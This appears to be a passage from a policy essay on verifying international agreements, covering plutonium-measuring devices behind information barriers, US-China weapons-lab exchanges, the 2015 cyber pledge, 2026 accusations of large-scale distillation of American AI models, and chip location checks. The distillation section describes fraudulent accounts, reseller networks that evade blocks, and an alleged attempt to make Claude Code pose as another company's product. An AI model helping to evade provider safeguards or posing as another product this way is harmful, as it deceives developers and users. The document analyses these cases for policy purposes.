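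3. A second detector counts neutrons. Plutonium-240 atoms sometimes split by themselves and release several neutrons at once, and the rate of these bursts gives the mass of plutonium-240. Dividing by its share gives the total. For example, 180 grams of plutonium-240 at a share of 6 per cent means 3 kilograms of plutonium.
4. A computer inside the barrier compares the results with the agreed thresholds.
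5. Lights on the outside turn green or red to show whether the container holds plutonium, whether it is weapons-grade and whether there is more than the agreed minimum. The computer keeps no record of the measurements, and opening the cabinet cuts the power.

The host has to be certain that the machine leaks nothing, so it wants to build the machine, or at least be the last to handle it. But that gives the inspectors reason to distrust the machine, and they have to be certain that its green light is accurate. Engineers dealt with this by using simple parts, letting inspectors pick duplicates at random to take apart, and testing the machine on plutonium samples whose composition was not secret. These checks help, but they don't fully rule out a hidden switch. A green light also shows only that the container holds enough plutonium of the right kind, not that the plutonium came from a dismantled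 warhead.

In August 2000 American scientists showed Russian colleagues at Los Alamos a prototype that measured a real weapon part behind a barrier. A Russian weapons laboratory later built another with American help and demonstrated it in 2009. The three parties had already closed the initiative in 2002, with a draft legal agreement that neither state ever signed. They had not settled how much plutonium each state would submit, whether it could take any back, or who would pay. The new governments in Washington and Moscow were less interested than their predecessors, and no treaty obliged either to go ahead.

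Politics was probably the main obstacle, though no inspector had ever relied on such a machine to check a host that was trying to cheat. In 2011, Pregenzer still listed monitoring material in secret forms as a technical challenge, and American and British scientists were working on it together. The idea has since reappeared in proposals for monitoring AI data centres.

### American visitors to China's weapons laboratories

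Chinese and American weapons scientists met through civilian physics. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recounts how Yang Fujia, a physicist from Shanghai, visited Los Alamos in 1978 and began arranging visits to China. Yang had close but little-known ties to China's weapons programme. In 1982 he got Harold Agnew into the Lop Nur test site, where Agnew walked through the tunnels and collected rock samples for Los Alamos to analyse. The laboratory wanted the samples because the strength of a seismic wave depends on the rock as well as the bomb, which is also why the geology of Kazakhstan mattered.

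Five Americans visited Lop Nur in 1990, and their hosts knew that three of them worked in intelligence. Yanliang Pan writes in The Foreign Service Journal that what American visitors learned about the tunnels later let the United States estimate the yields of Chinese weapons more precisely. Hecker thinks the Chinese were less interested in particular secrets than in how Americans organised a weapons laboratory and trained people for it.

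In October 1994 Hecker, who directed Los Alamos and had started the exchanges with Russia, took four colleagues to Mianyang in south-western China. Mianyang is the main site of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's warheads. His hosts wanted to work together on basic science, on safeguarding nuclear material and on making warheads safer. They were candid about many things, but Hecker did not know that the academy exploded a device at Lop Nur that same week to prove the principles of a more advanced warhead.

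The State Department had authorised a laboratory exchange that July but restricted it to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material. A group drawn from six American agencies supervised the contacts. These controls kept American warhead secrets out of the discussions, but Hecker complains that they also made Los Alamos lose touch with the weapons scientists it had just got to know. Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. The most important was a week-long demonstration at a civilian institute in Beijing in June 1998, which showed how to combine technologies into one system for protecting nuclear material.

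Hecker's account suggests that there was more contact with China than Ding allows for, and that Washington chose not to build on it. Hecker had recommended warhead safety as one of four subjects to start with. His account therefore gives Washington's motives a larger role than Ding does, although occasional visits still gave American scientists much less contact with Chinese scientists than they had with Russian ones.

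### The Cox Report

In 1995 a Chinese man walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, the warhead on American submarine missiles. Three years later a House of Representatives committee under Christopher Cox, which was investigating leaks of missile technology, widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. Its 1999 report concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. In March of that year the New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos. The government then fired a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee, who spent months in solitary confinement. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him.

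Hecker had led Los Alamos, the laboratory under suspicion, so he is hardly neutral. He calls Lee's security breaches egregious but maintains that nobody has proved the claims of Chinese spying there. In 1999 a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah confirmed that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage and had probably saved time with it. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. Hecker says the panel also advised against throwing out scientific contacts. By his own description, however, it asked for a separate assessment of the contacts and noted their potential value, which is a weaker endorsement.

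The joint projects can't have been the source of what the man in Taiwan brought, because they had not started in 1995. The dates don't rule out the earlier visits, which went back to 1978. The sceptics can also object without alleging theft. Hecker reports that China rebuilt its weapons academy as a modern research laboratory and apparently modelled it on the American system. If Chinese visitors came to learn how such a laboratory works, they could have learned that legally from hosts who gave away no secrets. Hecker would reply, correctly, that the exchange was cut short and that China did the rebuilding by itself, but the visits had already gone on for two decades.

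American agencies and Congress discouraged further contact, and the Chinese government broke off all relations with the Department of Energy's laboratories for several years. The report had humiliated Chinese scientists too. Hu Side, who had headed the weapons academy, told Hecker that even the friends and families of China's weapons pioneers seemed to believe the pioneers had stolen their achievements.

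When Hecker tried to revive the exchange in 2004, the Chinese general in charge asked for a letter stating that past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". The head of the American nuclear weapons agency favoured resuming work, but he could get other Bush administration officials to accept only "legal", not "beneficial". Neither the Bush nor the Obama administration ever put both words in writing.

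### The training centre outside Beijing

Cooperation continued with China's civilian nuclear agencies. Before the 2008 Olympics the two countries improved the protection of radioactive materials at seven or eight sites (accounts differ) near the venues. In January 2011 they agreed to build a Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security on the edge of Beijing. Pregenzer notes that its test facilities were to be modelled on those at Sandia. The centre opened in March 2016 under a Chinese state agency. It teaches people from across the region to detect intruders, test security equipment, respond to armed attacks and stop smugglers.

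A training centre for guards avoids most of the problems of the earlier programme. The methods it teaches are meant to spread, neither side has to enter the other's weapons sites, and the host keeps the building if relations go bad. But Americans learn little from it about how China protects its warheads. Hecker writes that nobody on the American side is sure how much the defence sites adopted, because direct contact had ended, but later says he believes that cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites. His first statement fits the evidence better.

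The official relationship soon shrank again. In 2018 the United States heavily restricted civil nuclear exports to China, citing theft and possible military use. According to the Justice Department, as Pan reports, Chinese hackers had broken into the American reactor company Westinghouse while it was negotiating a contract that would legally give China much of the technology it wanted. Pan still thinks both countries gained from the partnership, and points out that American builders learned from China's experience with Westinghouse's new reactor. He and Hecker are writing a history of civilian nuclear cooperation together, so their accounts are not independent.

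The remaining contact is unofficial. From 2014 to 2020, Stanford University ran workshops on nuclear terrorism and North Korea with experts from the Chinese weapons academy and other institutes. Brandt and Hecker, who took part, say the workshops largely avoided the danger of giving away technology. Participants discussed threats and what a security system must achieve, they explain, and left each country to design its own. The Covid pandemic halted the programme in early 2020.

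Another series of meetings is a Track II dialogue, in which experts from the two countries talk without officially representing their governments. Its American organiser is the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit. NTI (2026) reports that strategic competition has derailed official engagement on nuclear security, and that the experts met at the Beijing centre on 28 and 29 July 2026. According to Thorpe (2026), an NTI fellow, they agreed that humans should stay involved whenever nuclear facilities use AI to make decisions, that the IAEA should have the money and authority to govern such uses, and that no state should attack nuclear facilities in war. These positions are sensible but not binding, and both accounts come from one of the hosts.

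### Two partners compared

Personal trust lasted longer than official cooperation in China. Hecker and Hu Side met again in 2004 and went on working together for years. But weapons scientists need permission to travel and talk, and governments withdrew it when relations broke down, over spying in China's case and Crimea in Russia's. The exchange with Russia lasted about four times as long as the formal one with China. Fear for the safety of Russia's weapons during the country's turmoil helped keep it going, but Hecker expected similar turmoil in China and didn't find it. He stresses that the Americans and Russians worked as equals, having carried out 1,054 and 715 nuclear tests respectively, whereas China had carried out about 45 and had more to learn. This imbalance made it easier for American critics to describe any exchange as a gift to China.

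Russia and China both changed how they guarded nuclear material. China also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, stopped supplying nuclear goods to countries without inspections and built a system of export controls. Pan credits American diplomacy, technical help and, above all, the prospect of buying American reactors, which Washington made conditional on better behaviour. Scientists trained the officials who carried out the new rules, but the offer of trade seems to have done more to persuade Beijing to adopt them.

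There is little evidence that cooperation between the laboratories affected the size of arsenals. China now has perhaps 600 warheads, refuses to join talks on limits and may have more than 1,000 by 2030, according to the US government. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in 2026. Hecker believes that contacts with China could have laid a foundation for official talks on restraint if Washington had not cut them off. That is possible, but the American laboratories had far more contact with Russia, and the limits on American and Russian weapons still ended. He also cites Brad Roberts, an American nuclear policy expert, who reviewed semi-official nuclear talks with China and found that they improved understanding but produced no lasting changes in policy.

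China's weapons academy did keep one foreign partner, the Russian weapons institutes. They began working together in the early 1990s, at about the time the Russian institutes began working with the Americans, and were still cooperating in 2020. In Hecker's reading, Russian publications on this cooperation deal mostly with science relevant to nuclear weapons and hardly mention the security of nuclear material.

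## Promises not to steal: the 2015 cyber pledge and the 2026 dispute over copied models

Accusations of theft ended the laboratory exchange between the United States and China. In September 2015 the two governments tried to address theft directly. Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping each promised that his government would not hack companies for their commercial secrets. This is the closest precedent for a promise not to steal AI models. It was easy to make because it involved no inspections, shared equipment or visits.

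### What the two presidents promised

The White House fact sheet *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) sets out the terms of the pledge. Neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information, to give companies or industries a competitive advantage.

The pledge binds only governments, so a company or criminal gang that hacks on its own account does not break it. A government that helps such hackers breaks it only if it does so knowingly. Bribing an engineer for a blueprint doesn't count, because no computer is involved. The largest gap is espionage for national security. The pledge bans only theft meant to help companies compete, so it allows a state to hack a manufacturer to learn how a missile works, or a ministry to read its messages.

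The pledge included no way to check compliance and no penalty for breaking it. The two governments agreed to answer each other's requests for information about malicious hacking, to help investigate it as far as their own laws allowed, and to report back on the results. Senior officials would meet twice a year to review how well this worked, with a hotline for disputes. This meant sharing details of particular cases, but neither government had to show the other how it protected its networks.

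At his joint news conference with Xi, Obama said that the United States did not spy for commercial gain, so by his account the promise required his government to give up nothing (The American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015). He said Xi had told him that he could not guarantee the behaviour of every one of China's 1.3 billion people. Obama accepted this but kept the option of sanctions and asked whether actions would follow the words. Xi asked the Americans to raise their concerns through existing channels and not to politicise them.

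### Counting break-ins

The most detailed public evidence on what happened next comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. It covers 72 groups of hackers that FireEye suspected of working in China or for the Chinese state. The company used records from early 2013 to mid-2016, which came from its investigations of break-ins, the customer networks it monitored and its detection products. It counted a "compromise" each time a group entered a victim's network remotely. It found 262 compromises, of which 182 were in the United States and 80 were in 25 other countries.

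The number of break-ins had been falling since mid-2014. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the drop at 90 per cent in two years and reported that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its promise. But between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan.

FireEye counted every break-in by a suspected Chinese group, whatever the purpose, while the pledge banned only commercial theft. The total could have fallen because the groups lost interest in government secrets, without any change in commercial theft. All 13 active groups could also have been looking for military information, which the pledge allowed. Laura Galante, FireEye's director of threat intelligence, said it was difficult to know whether the intruders worked for the state and whether their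 motives were economic, according to Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016). She was more confident that they were stealing less data. However, FireEye could see only some of the activity, depending on who its customers were.

### Why the numbers fell

The order of events helps to separate the possible causes.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2013 | Mandiant, later part of FireEye, accuses a Chinese army unit of years of corporate theft |
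| May 2014 | The United States charges five Chinese army officers with commercial hacking |
| Mid-2014 | Break-ins start to fall |
| April 2015 | Obama authorises sanctions against hackers |
| Summer 2015 | Break-ins fall most steeply; by the end of August the press reports that sanctions on Chinese companies are in preparation |
| 25 September 2015 | Obama and Xi announce the pledge |
| 31 December 2015 | China moves its military hackers into a new Strategic Support Force |

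The pledge can't have started the decline, which began more than a year earlier. The negotiations may have contributed to the steep drop in the summer of 2015, because Beijing had reason to show restraint before Xi's visit. But the threat of sanctions peaked in the same weeks. Shortly before Xi arrived, Obama told American business leaders he was preparing measures to show China that this was "not just a matter of us being mildly upset".

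The timing of the declines fits American pressure better than the pledge, since one followed the criminal charges and the other coincided with the talk of sanctions. American officials also believed that the Chinese military had cut back its hacking after the charges, according to a press report reposted in CyberCureME's *Chinese hacking activity down sharply since mid-2014, researchers say*, though this view credited their own government's policy. Kevin Mandia, who founded Mandiant and had just taken over FireEye, similarly gave some of the credit to embarrassment over Mandiant's own 2013 report, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*.

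Xi had begun to centralise control well before the new Strategic Support Force, which came too late to explain the start of the decline in hacking. From 2012 he cracked down on officials and soldiers who used state resources for their own ends, and in February 2014 he took personal charge of a new group on internet security. Army hackers who stole company secrets for private profit would have had good reason to stop. If this was the main cause, the decline had little to do with restraint towards the United States, and hacking would probably increase again once the reorganisation was complete.

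Better concealment is the hardest explanation to rule out, because the count leaves out thefts that nobody noticed. But it probably doesn't explain the whole decline. Dozens of groups would have had to become much harder to detect at about the same time, and FireEye found no coordinated change among those still active. Each had adjusted its methods separately, partly in response to public exposure. Some concealment is still likely, and SecurityWeek described the remaining attacks as more focused and calculated.

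Most likely, American pressure and Xi's clean-up together reduced the hacking, and the pledge gave China a way to avoid sanctions by promising to continue what it had already begun. If so, the restraint would last only as long as Beijing had something to gain from it.

### The American findings of 2018

In March 2018 the US Trade Representative (USTR), the office that handles American trade policy, published a 215-page report on an investigation into how China obtained foreign technology. In the report, which Asia Times quotes, USTR accused the Chinese government of conducting and supporting intrusions into American companies' networks for over a decade. USTR said cyber theft had become one of China's preferred methods partly because China could plausibly deny it. President Trump responded that month by ordering tariffs in a memorandum printed in the Federal Register (2018). In November,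 USTR added that the theft had become more frequent and more sophisticated since March.

These findings are weaker evidence about the pledge than they sound. A charge that covers more than ten years mixes thefts from before and after September 2015. According to FreightWaves' *USTR: China hasn't stopped unfair actions*, the November claim rested partly on a security company's finding that attacks on manufacturers had risen sharply in a single quarter. The government was also arguing for tariffs, and its officials were imprecise with numbers. Peter Navarro, a White House trade adviser, put losses from cyber theft in the hundreds of billions of dollars, while the administration's cyber strategy that September put intellectual-property theft in the trillions.

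Softpedia's *Chinese failed to fix unfair practices behind trade conflict* reports that the November update also cited criminal charges against a dozen people and entities with Chinese connections over high-tech and aerospace secrets. Charges are stronger evidence than general claims, because prosecutors have to describe particular acts and expect to defend their case in court. But charges may come years after the theft, so those from 2018 do not necessarily show that anyone broke a promise made in 2015.

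Hacking of American companies clearly continued and may well have increased by 2018. The public evidence doesn't show when the lull ended, or how much of the later hacking was the kind the pledge banned. In 2026, Lohn remembers the optimism of 2015 but hears much less of it. He is unsure whether the hoped-for restraint would even have covered the theft of data on about half of all Americans from the credit agency Equifax. Such data is useful to spies even if it helps no company.

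### The accusations of 2026

In 2026, the American AI companies complained mainly about distillation, in which the copier can collect a model's answers through customer accounts without breaking into a network.

In February, Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers, MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, they went through commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once and mixed their questions with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it within hours. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) attributes more than 3.4 million to Moonshot.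 DeepSeek, the best known of the three, therefore accounted for only a small share. It used Claude partly to grade answers so that its own model could learn from the grades.

OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written software to collect its models' answers automatically and get around its access restrictions. Google reported similar attempts against its Gemini models.

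The US government then took up the complaint. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. In July the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions.

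On 8 September three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens of text from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies described a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", that hid where requests came from, and systems that switched automatically to another route when a developer blocked one. They said MiniMax had also tried to trick Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, into acting as if it were a MiniMax product.

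The agencies advised American developers to subtly alter their models' answers to customers they suspected of copying the models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) objects that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

China's foreign ministry denied the charge. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, credited the country's progress to self-reliance in science and technology, asked the United States to stop making false accusations, and called for more cooperation on AI, according to Rozen and Vicens (2026), in *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology*. China also replied that distillation is common throughout the industry, Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* reports. That is true, and the American agencies call distillation a legitimate technique, but they object to the scale and deception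 of the alleged copying.

### How much the copying explains

The accusations are detailed, and three competing American companies reported similar conduct, so they are unlikely to be baseless. But Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser on China who favours sanctions, points out that the evidence for who was responsible comes from the victims' own investigations. He wants an American government body to learn to verify such attacks independently before Washington punishes anyone.

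Such a check might clear up some oddities in the agencies' list. The list includes GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. They also say Moonshot copied GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download. Fedasiuk would treat distilling an open model like that as fair competition.

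The agencies also claim that distillation is the core of the six companies' development strategy, but Fedasiuk disagrees. He attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and he considers Moonshot's work on coordinating many AI agents to be the company's own. He expects that ending distillation attacks would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. Even Just Security, which argues for sanctions, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much a model gains from a given campaign.

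The volume of text alone doesn't settle the question. A few billion tokens are a small part of the trillions used to train large models, but a model can learn far more from worked examples of good reasoning than from the same amount of ordinary text. The agencies have a stronger case that DeepSeek's famous training cost of $5.6 million is misleading if it leaves out the cost of getting such data. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Kratsios accepted that the copies do not match the full abilities of the originals.

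### Could a similar pledge protect model weights?

The 2015 pledge already covers some theft of model weights. A developer's weights are confidential business information, so China would break the pledge if its state hackers copied them for Alibaba to use in a competing service.

But an intelligence service might copy the weights of Anthropic's Mythos to find out which software flaws it can exploit. That would be espionage for national security, which the pledge allows, and American agencies would presumably want to do the same with a Chinese model that could attack American networks. The service would hold the same file a commercial thief would take. It could later pass the file to a company, and outsiders couldn't tell why it was originally stolen. A rule based on purpose therefore works tolerably well for a price list, which has little military use, but badly for a model that is both a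 commercial product and a weapon.

The obvious alternative, a ban on stealing weights for any purpose, would be much clearer, but each government would have to stop spying on the technology it fears most and trust the other to do the same. Neither could expect to catch a competent cheat. The incentive to cheat would also grow as models became more dangerous, which is when the ban would matter most.

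The two governments might find it easier to promise never to publish stolen weights or give them to companies. A developer could check whether a published model was made from its stolen weights by comparing the two sets of weights. This check would not work for models that companies keep on their own servers, as Chinese developers have begun to do with more of theirs.

None of these promises would cover distillation. Under FireEye's definition, Anthropic's 16 million exchanges would not count as compromises, because nobody broke into its network. Lohn is not certain that American law on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage forbids distillation. Fedasiuk thinks trade-secret law fits best, because he sees the secret as the model's overall behaviour, which a copier can extract only over millions of conversations. He would punish the deception (false identities and systems built to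 evade detection) but not distillation itself.

A pledge could use the same line, since nobody would have to work out how much the copy had learned. But Beijing could object that a Chinese company cannot open an honest account, because the leading American developers don't sell to customers in China. It could also point out that American developers trained on other people's work without permission, and that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books. Fedasiuk replies that the books' authors could sue Anthropic in court, whereas no court could make Moonshot pay Anthropic.

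Even if all the American allegations are true, China may not have broken a pledge worded like the 2015 one. The agencies alleged only that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". A government that knows what its companies are doing and does not stop them has not clearly supported them. In the 2015 agreement, each side also promised to help stop malicious cyber activity coming from its own territory, which would be the more useful part to reuse. But a government that regards distillation as normal business would not accept that it is malicious.

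Accusations would also be hard to prove. An accuser has to show that someone copied the model, which company was behind the accounts, and whether a government was behind the company. Resellers that pool many customers make the company hard to identify, and evidence of a government's role usually depends on secret intelligence. Showing Beijing the evidence would also teach copiers what to avoid. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that American agencies have already published some of the signs, including accounts that run day and night and new subscriptions that reach their limit immediately. Copiers could avoid the first sign by programming in pauses. The American body that Fedasiuk proposes might make sanctions fairer, but China would be unlikely to accept its verdict.

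If the 2015 pledge depended mainly on the threat of sanctions, a new pledge would probably need a similar threat. Just Security proposes starting with export restrictions on the companies, then imposing sanctions on the people and resellers involved, and cutting the companies off from American business only if they continue. At each stage the United States would say what China could do to ease the pressure, such as making verifiable commitments to end the campaigns. China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, as it has done before. Tom Uren, a cybersecurity writer, doubts that the April plan will worry Chinese developers much (Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*), and Fedasiuk admits that a determined company could go through intermediaries in other countries. Just Security would also exempt talks on AI safety from the export restrictions, so that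 a dispute over theft would not end them as it ended the exchange between the weapons laboratories.

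## Exported AI chips: location checks for China and security conditions in the Gulf

The 2015 pledge gave neither government a way to check on the other. Chips are easier to check on because their approximate location can be verified. American companies design most of the best AI chips, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted their sale to China. Smugglers get round the restrictions by buying chips for a data centre in a country such as Malaysia and then moving them to China. Some American politicians therefore want exported chips to report their location. Chinese officials suspect that an American server receiving these reports might also be able to control the chips.

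### How a chip proves where it is

Satellite navigation would work badly. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS signals are too easy to fake and often don't get through the walls of a data centre. The leading proposal is to time a message instead:

1. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it, and sends back the result. Only that chip can produce the right answer, and it can't prepare the answer in advance.
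3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.
4. Other servers do the same, and the chip must be somewhere within range of all of them.

The delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

d ≤ v(t − p) / 2

where d is the distance from the server, v is the speed of the signal, t is the total time and p is the shortest time in which the chip could have computed its answer. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* gives the speed of light as 300 km per millisecond in empty space and about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. Suppose a reply takes 10 milliseconds and the chip answers instantly. The signal can have covered at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. If the chip needs at least 2 milliseconds to compute its signature, only 8 are left for travel, and the limit shrinks to 800 km.

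A rough location is often enough to detect smuggling. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a Singapore server by fibre. A chip in nearby southern Malaysia could reply much faster. Even if a smuggler had a direct radio link at nearly the speed of light, a 10-millisecond reply would put the chip within 1,500 km of the server, which rules out mainland China. The same reply to a server in Hanoi would not rule out China, because the border is less than 200 km away.

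Network delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never nearer. Cables take detours and routers hold messages up, so a chip 300 km away might take 10 milliseconds to reply. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is where its owner claims, as the researcher Erich Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A slow reply means little until someone has repeated the test or visited the site. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats converting delay into distance and converting distances into a position as separate technical problems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this way of locating chips as highly feasible but relatively imprecise.

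A smuggler might use a computer in Malaysia to relay the server's message to a chip in China and send back the reply. This hides the chip's internet address, but the extra distance still delays the reply. To avoid that delay, the relay must answer by itself, which requires copying the secret key out of the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to the chip might be able to copy the key. They propose identifying each chip by the peculiarities of its hardware instead, and their method identified up to 100 per cent of chips correctly in small-scale tests.

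An operator could also reinstall older firmware, the chip's built-in software, that lacks the check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says the protection against this on Nvidia's H100 chip is probably too weak. The chip may also stop answering, and the server can't distinguish a chip on its way to China from one that is switched off.

According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), engineers have built a rudimentary version of the method for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version, which measures communication delays to servers that Nvidia runs.

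### The H20 dispute

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some way of knowing where exported AI chips are. As drafted, it accepted inspections, sworn statements from companies or timed signals. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found signals to be the cheapest of the three.

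On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American rules. The US government had blocked sales of the H20 in April and had only just said it would allow them again. The regulator cited the American proposals for tracking chips and claimed that, according to American experts, Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post that a kill switch would be a gift to hackers.

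The regulator gave no technical evidence when it announced the summons. Within weeks, the press reported that Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the H20, which suited Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. So the dispute may have had as much to do with industrial policy as with security. But the fear had some basis. The United States keeps Huawei's equipment out of its own networks for similar reasons, and that August Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. Those trackers were not in the chips, but a Chinese buyer can hardly prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors contains no hidden switch. Pakistani officials had the same worry about American locks for their warheads.

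A timed signal can't switch anything off by itself, a point the bill's supporters stress. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches. However, the text it quotes only rules out reading the bill as requiring features that hinder the chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A manufacturer could still add a kill switch, and a later Congress could still require one.

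Some Americans want to go further than location checks. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from a Washington think tank, raised the possibility that regulators might one day remotely lock chips located in forbidden places. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, plans to propose next year that advanced chips be required to have a licence to operate, which each chip would have to verify before connecting. Beijing can reasonably see the location check as a first step towards such controls.

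### American rules at the end of 2026

The chip industry also opposed the bill. In March 2026 its American trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately disagreed in technical discussions with him. He told MIT Technology Review that their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, and Foster admits that the company never put anything in writing.

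The Chip Security Act is now close to becoming law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December 2026 the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century. The Act would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so it might not lead to timed signals at all. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached forbidden users.

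Nvidia is introducing location checks without waiting for a law to require them. On 30 November it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far and lets customers show American inspectors where their chips are. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it uses communication delays and data from the servers to locate chips. Nvidia will also inspect some sites in person, but it has not disclosed any penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

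These checks mainly concern chips that are supposed to stay out of China. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the current terms for limited exports to China of the H200, a chip one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell line. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials decide each application for such chips individually instead of normally refusing it. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay American customers' orders, and may ship to China no more than half as many units of the product as it ships to users in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers and keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. Before each shipment leaves the United States, samples must be tested there by an independent laboratory that has its headquarters in the country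 and is not controlled by a Chinese company.

The laboratory checks that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims. The test does not show the buyer that the chips are free of tampering, and a suspicious buyer might see a stop at an American laboratory as a chance to tamper with them.

Few chips have been sold by this route. By April, as Lohn noted, Chinese buyers had not bought the chips Washington had cleared. In November Nvidia announced that it had stopped selling licensed H200s, although it earned $2.4 billion in the China region from less advanced chips in the three months to October. The January conditions focus on quantities, testing and customers, so fear of tracking can't fully explain the low sales. The AI Overwatch Act, part of the same defence bill, would bar exports of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

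### Renting instead of smuggling

A chip in Malaysia can pass every location check while a company in China uses it over the internet. The United States addressed this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

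Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Officials count linked data centres as one to stop a company from dividing its work among several sites. The rule also covers a customer in another country that trains models for a Chinese company. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data centre won't say who its customers are, the supplier is treated as knowing about a forbidden use. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt, though the rule's preamble seems to contradict this.

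Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, unless the recipient belongs to an American company. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Commerce Department may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting their exports to the United States.

The department may not have the authority for all this. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it had previously advised that export controls did not cover computing power provided as a service, and it had supported a separate bill to change that. The AI Overwatch Act also has provisions on remote access.

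The new rule loosened one control by removing the export category for AI model weights, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports. The Biden administration had created that category in January 2025 as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The government had never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so little changed in practice, but American export policy now focuses on who can use the chips rather than where the weights go.

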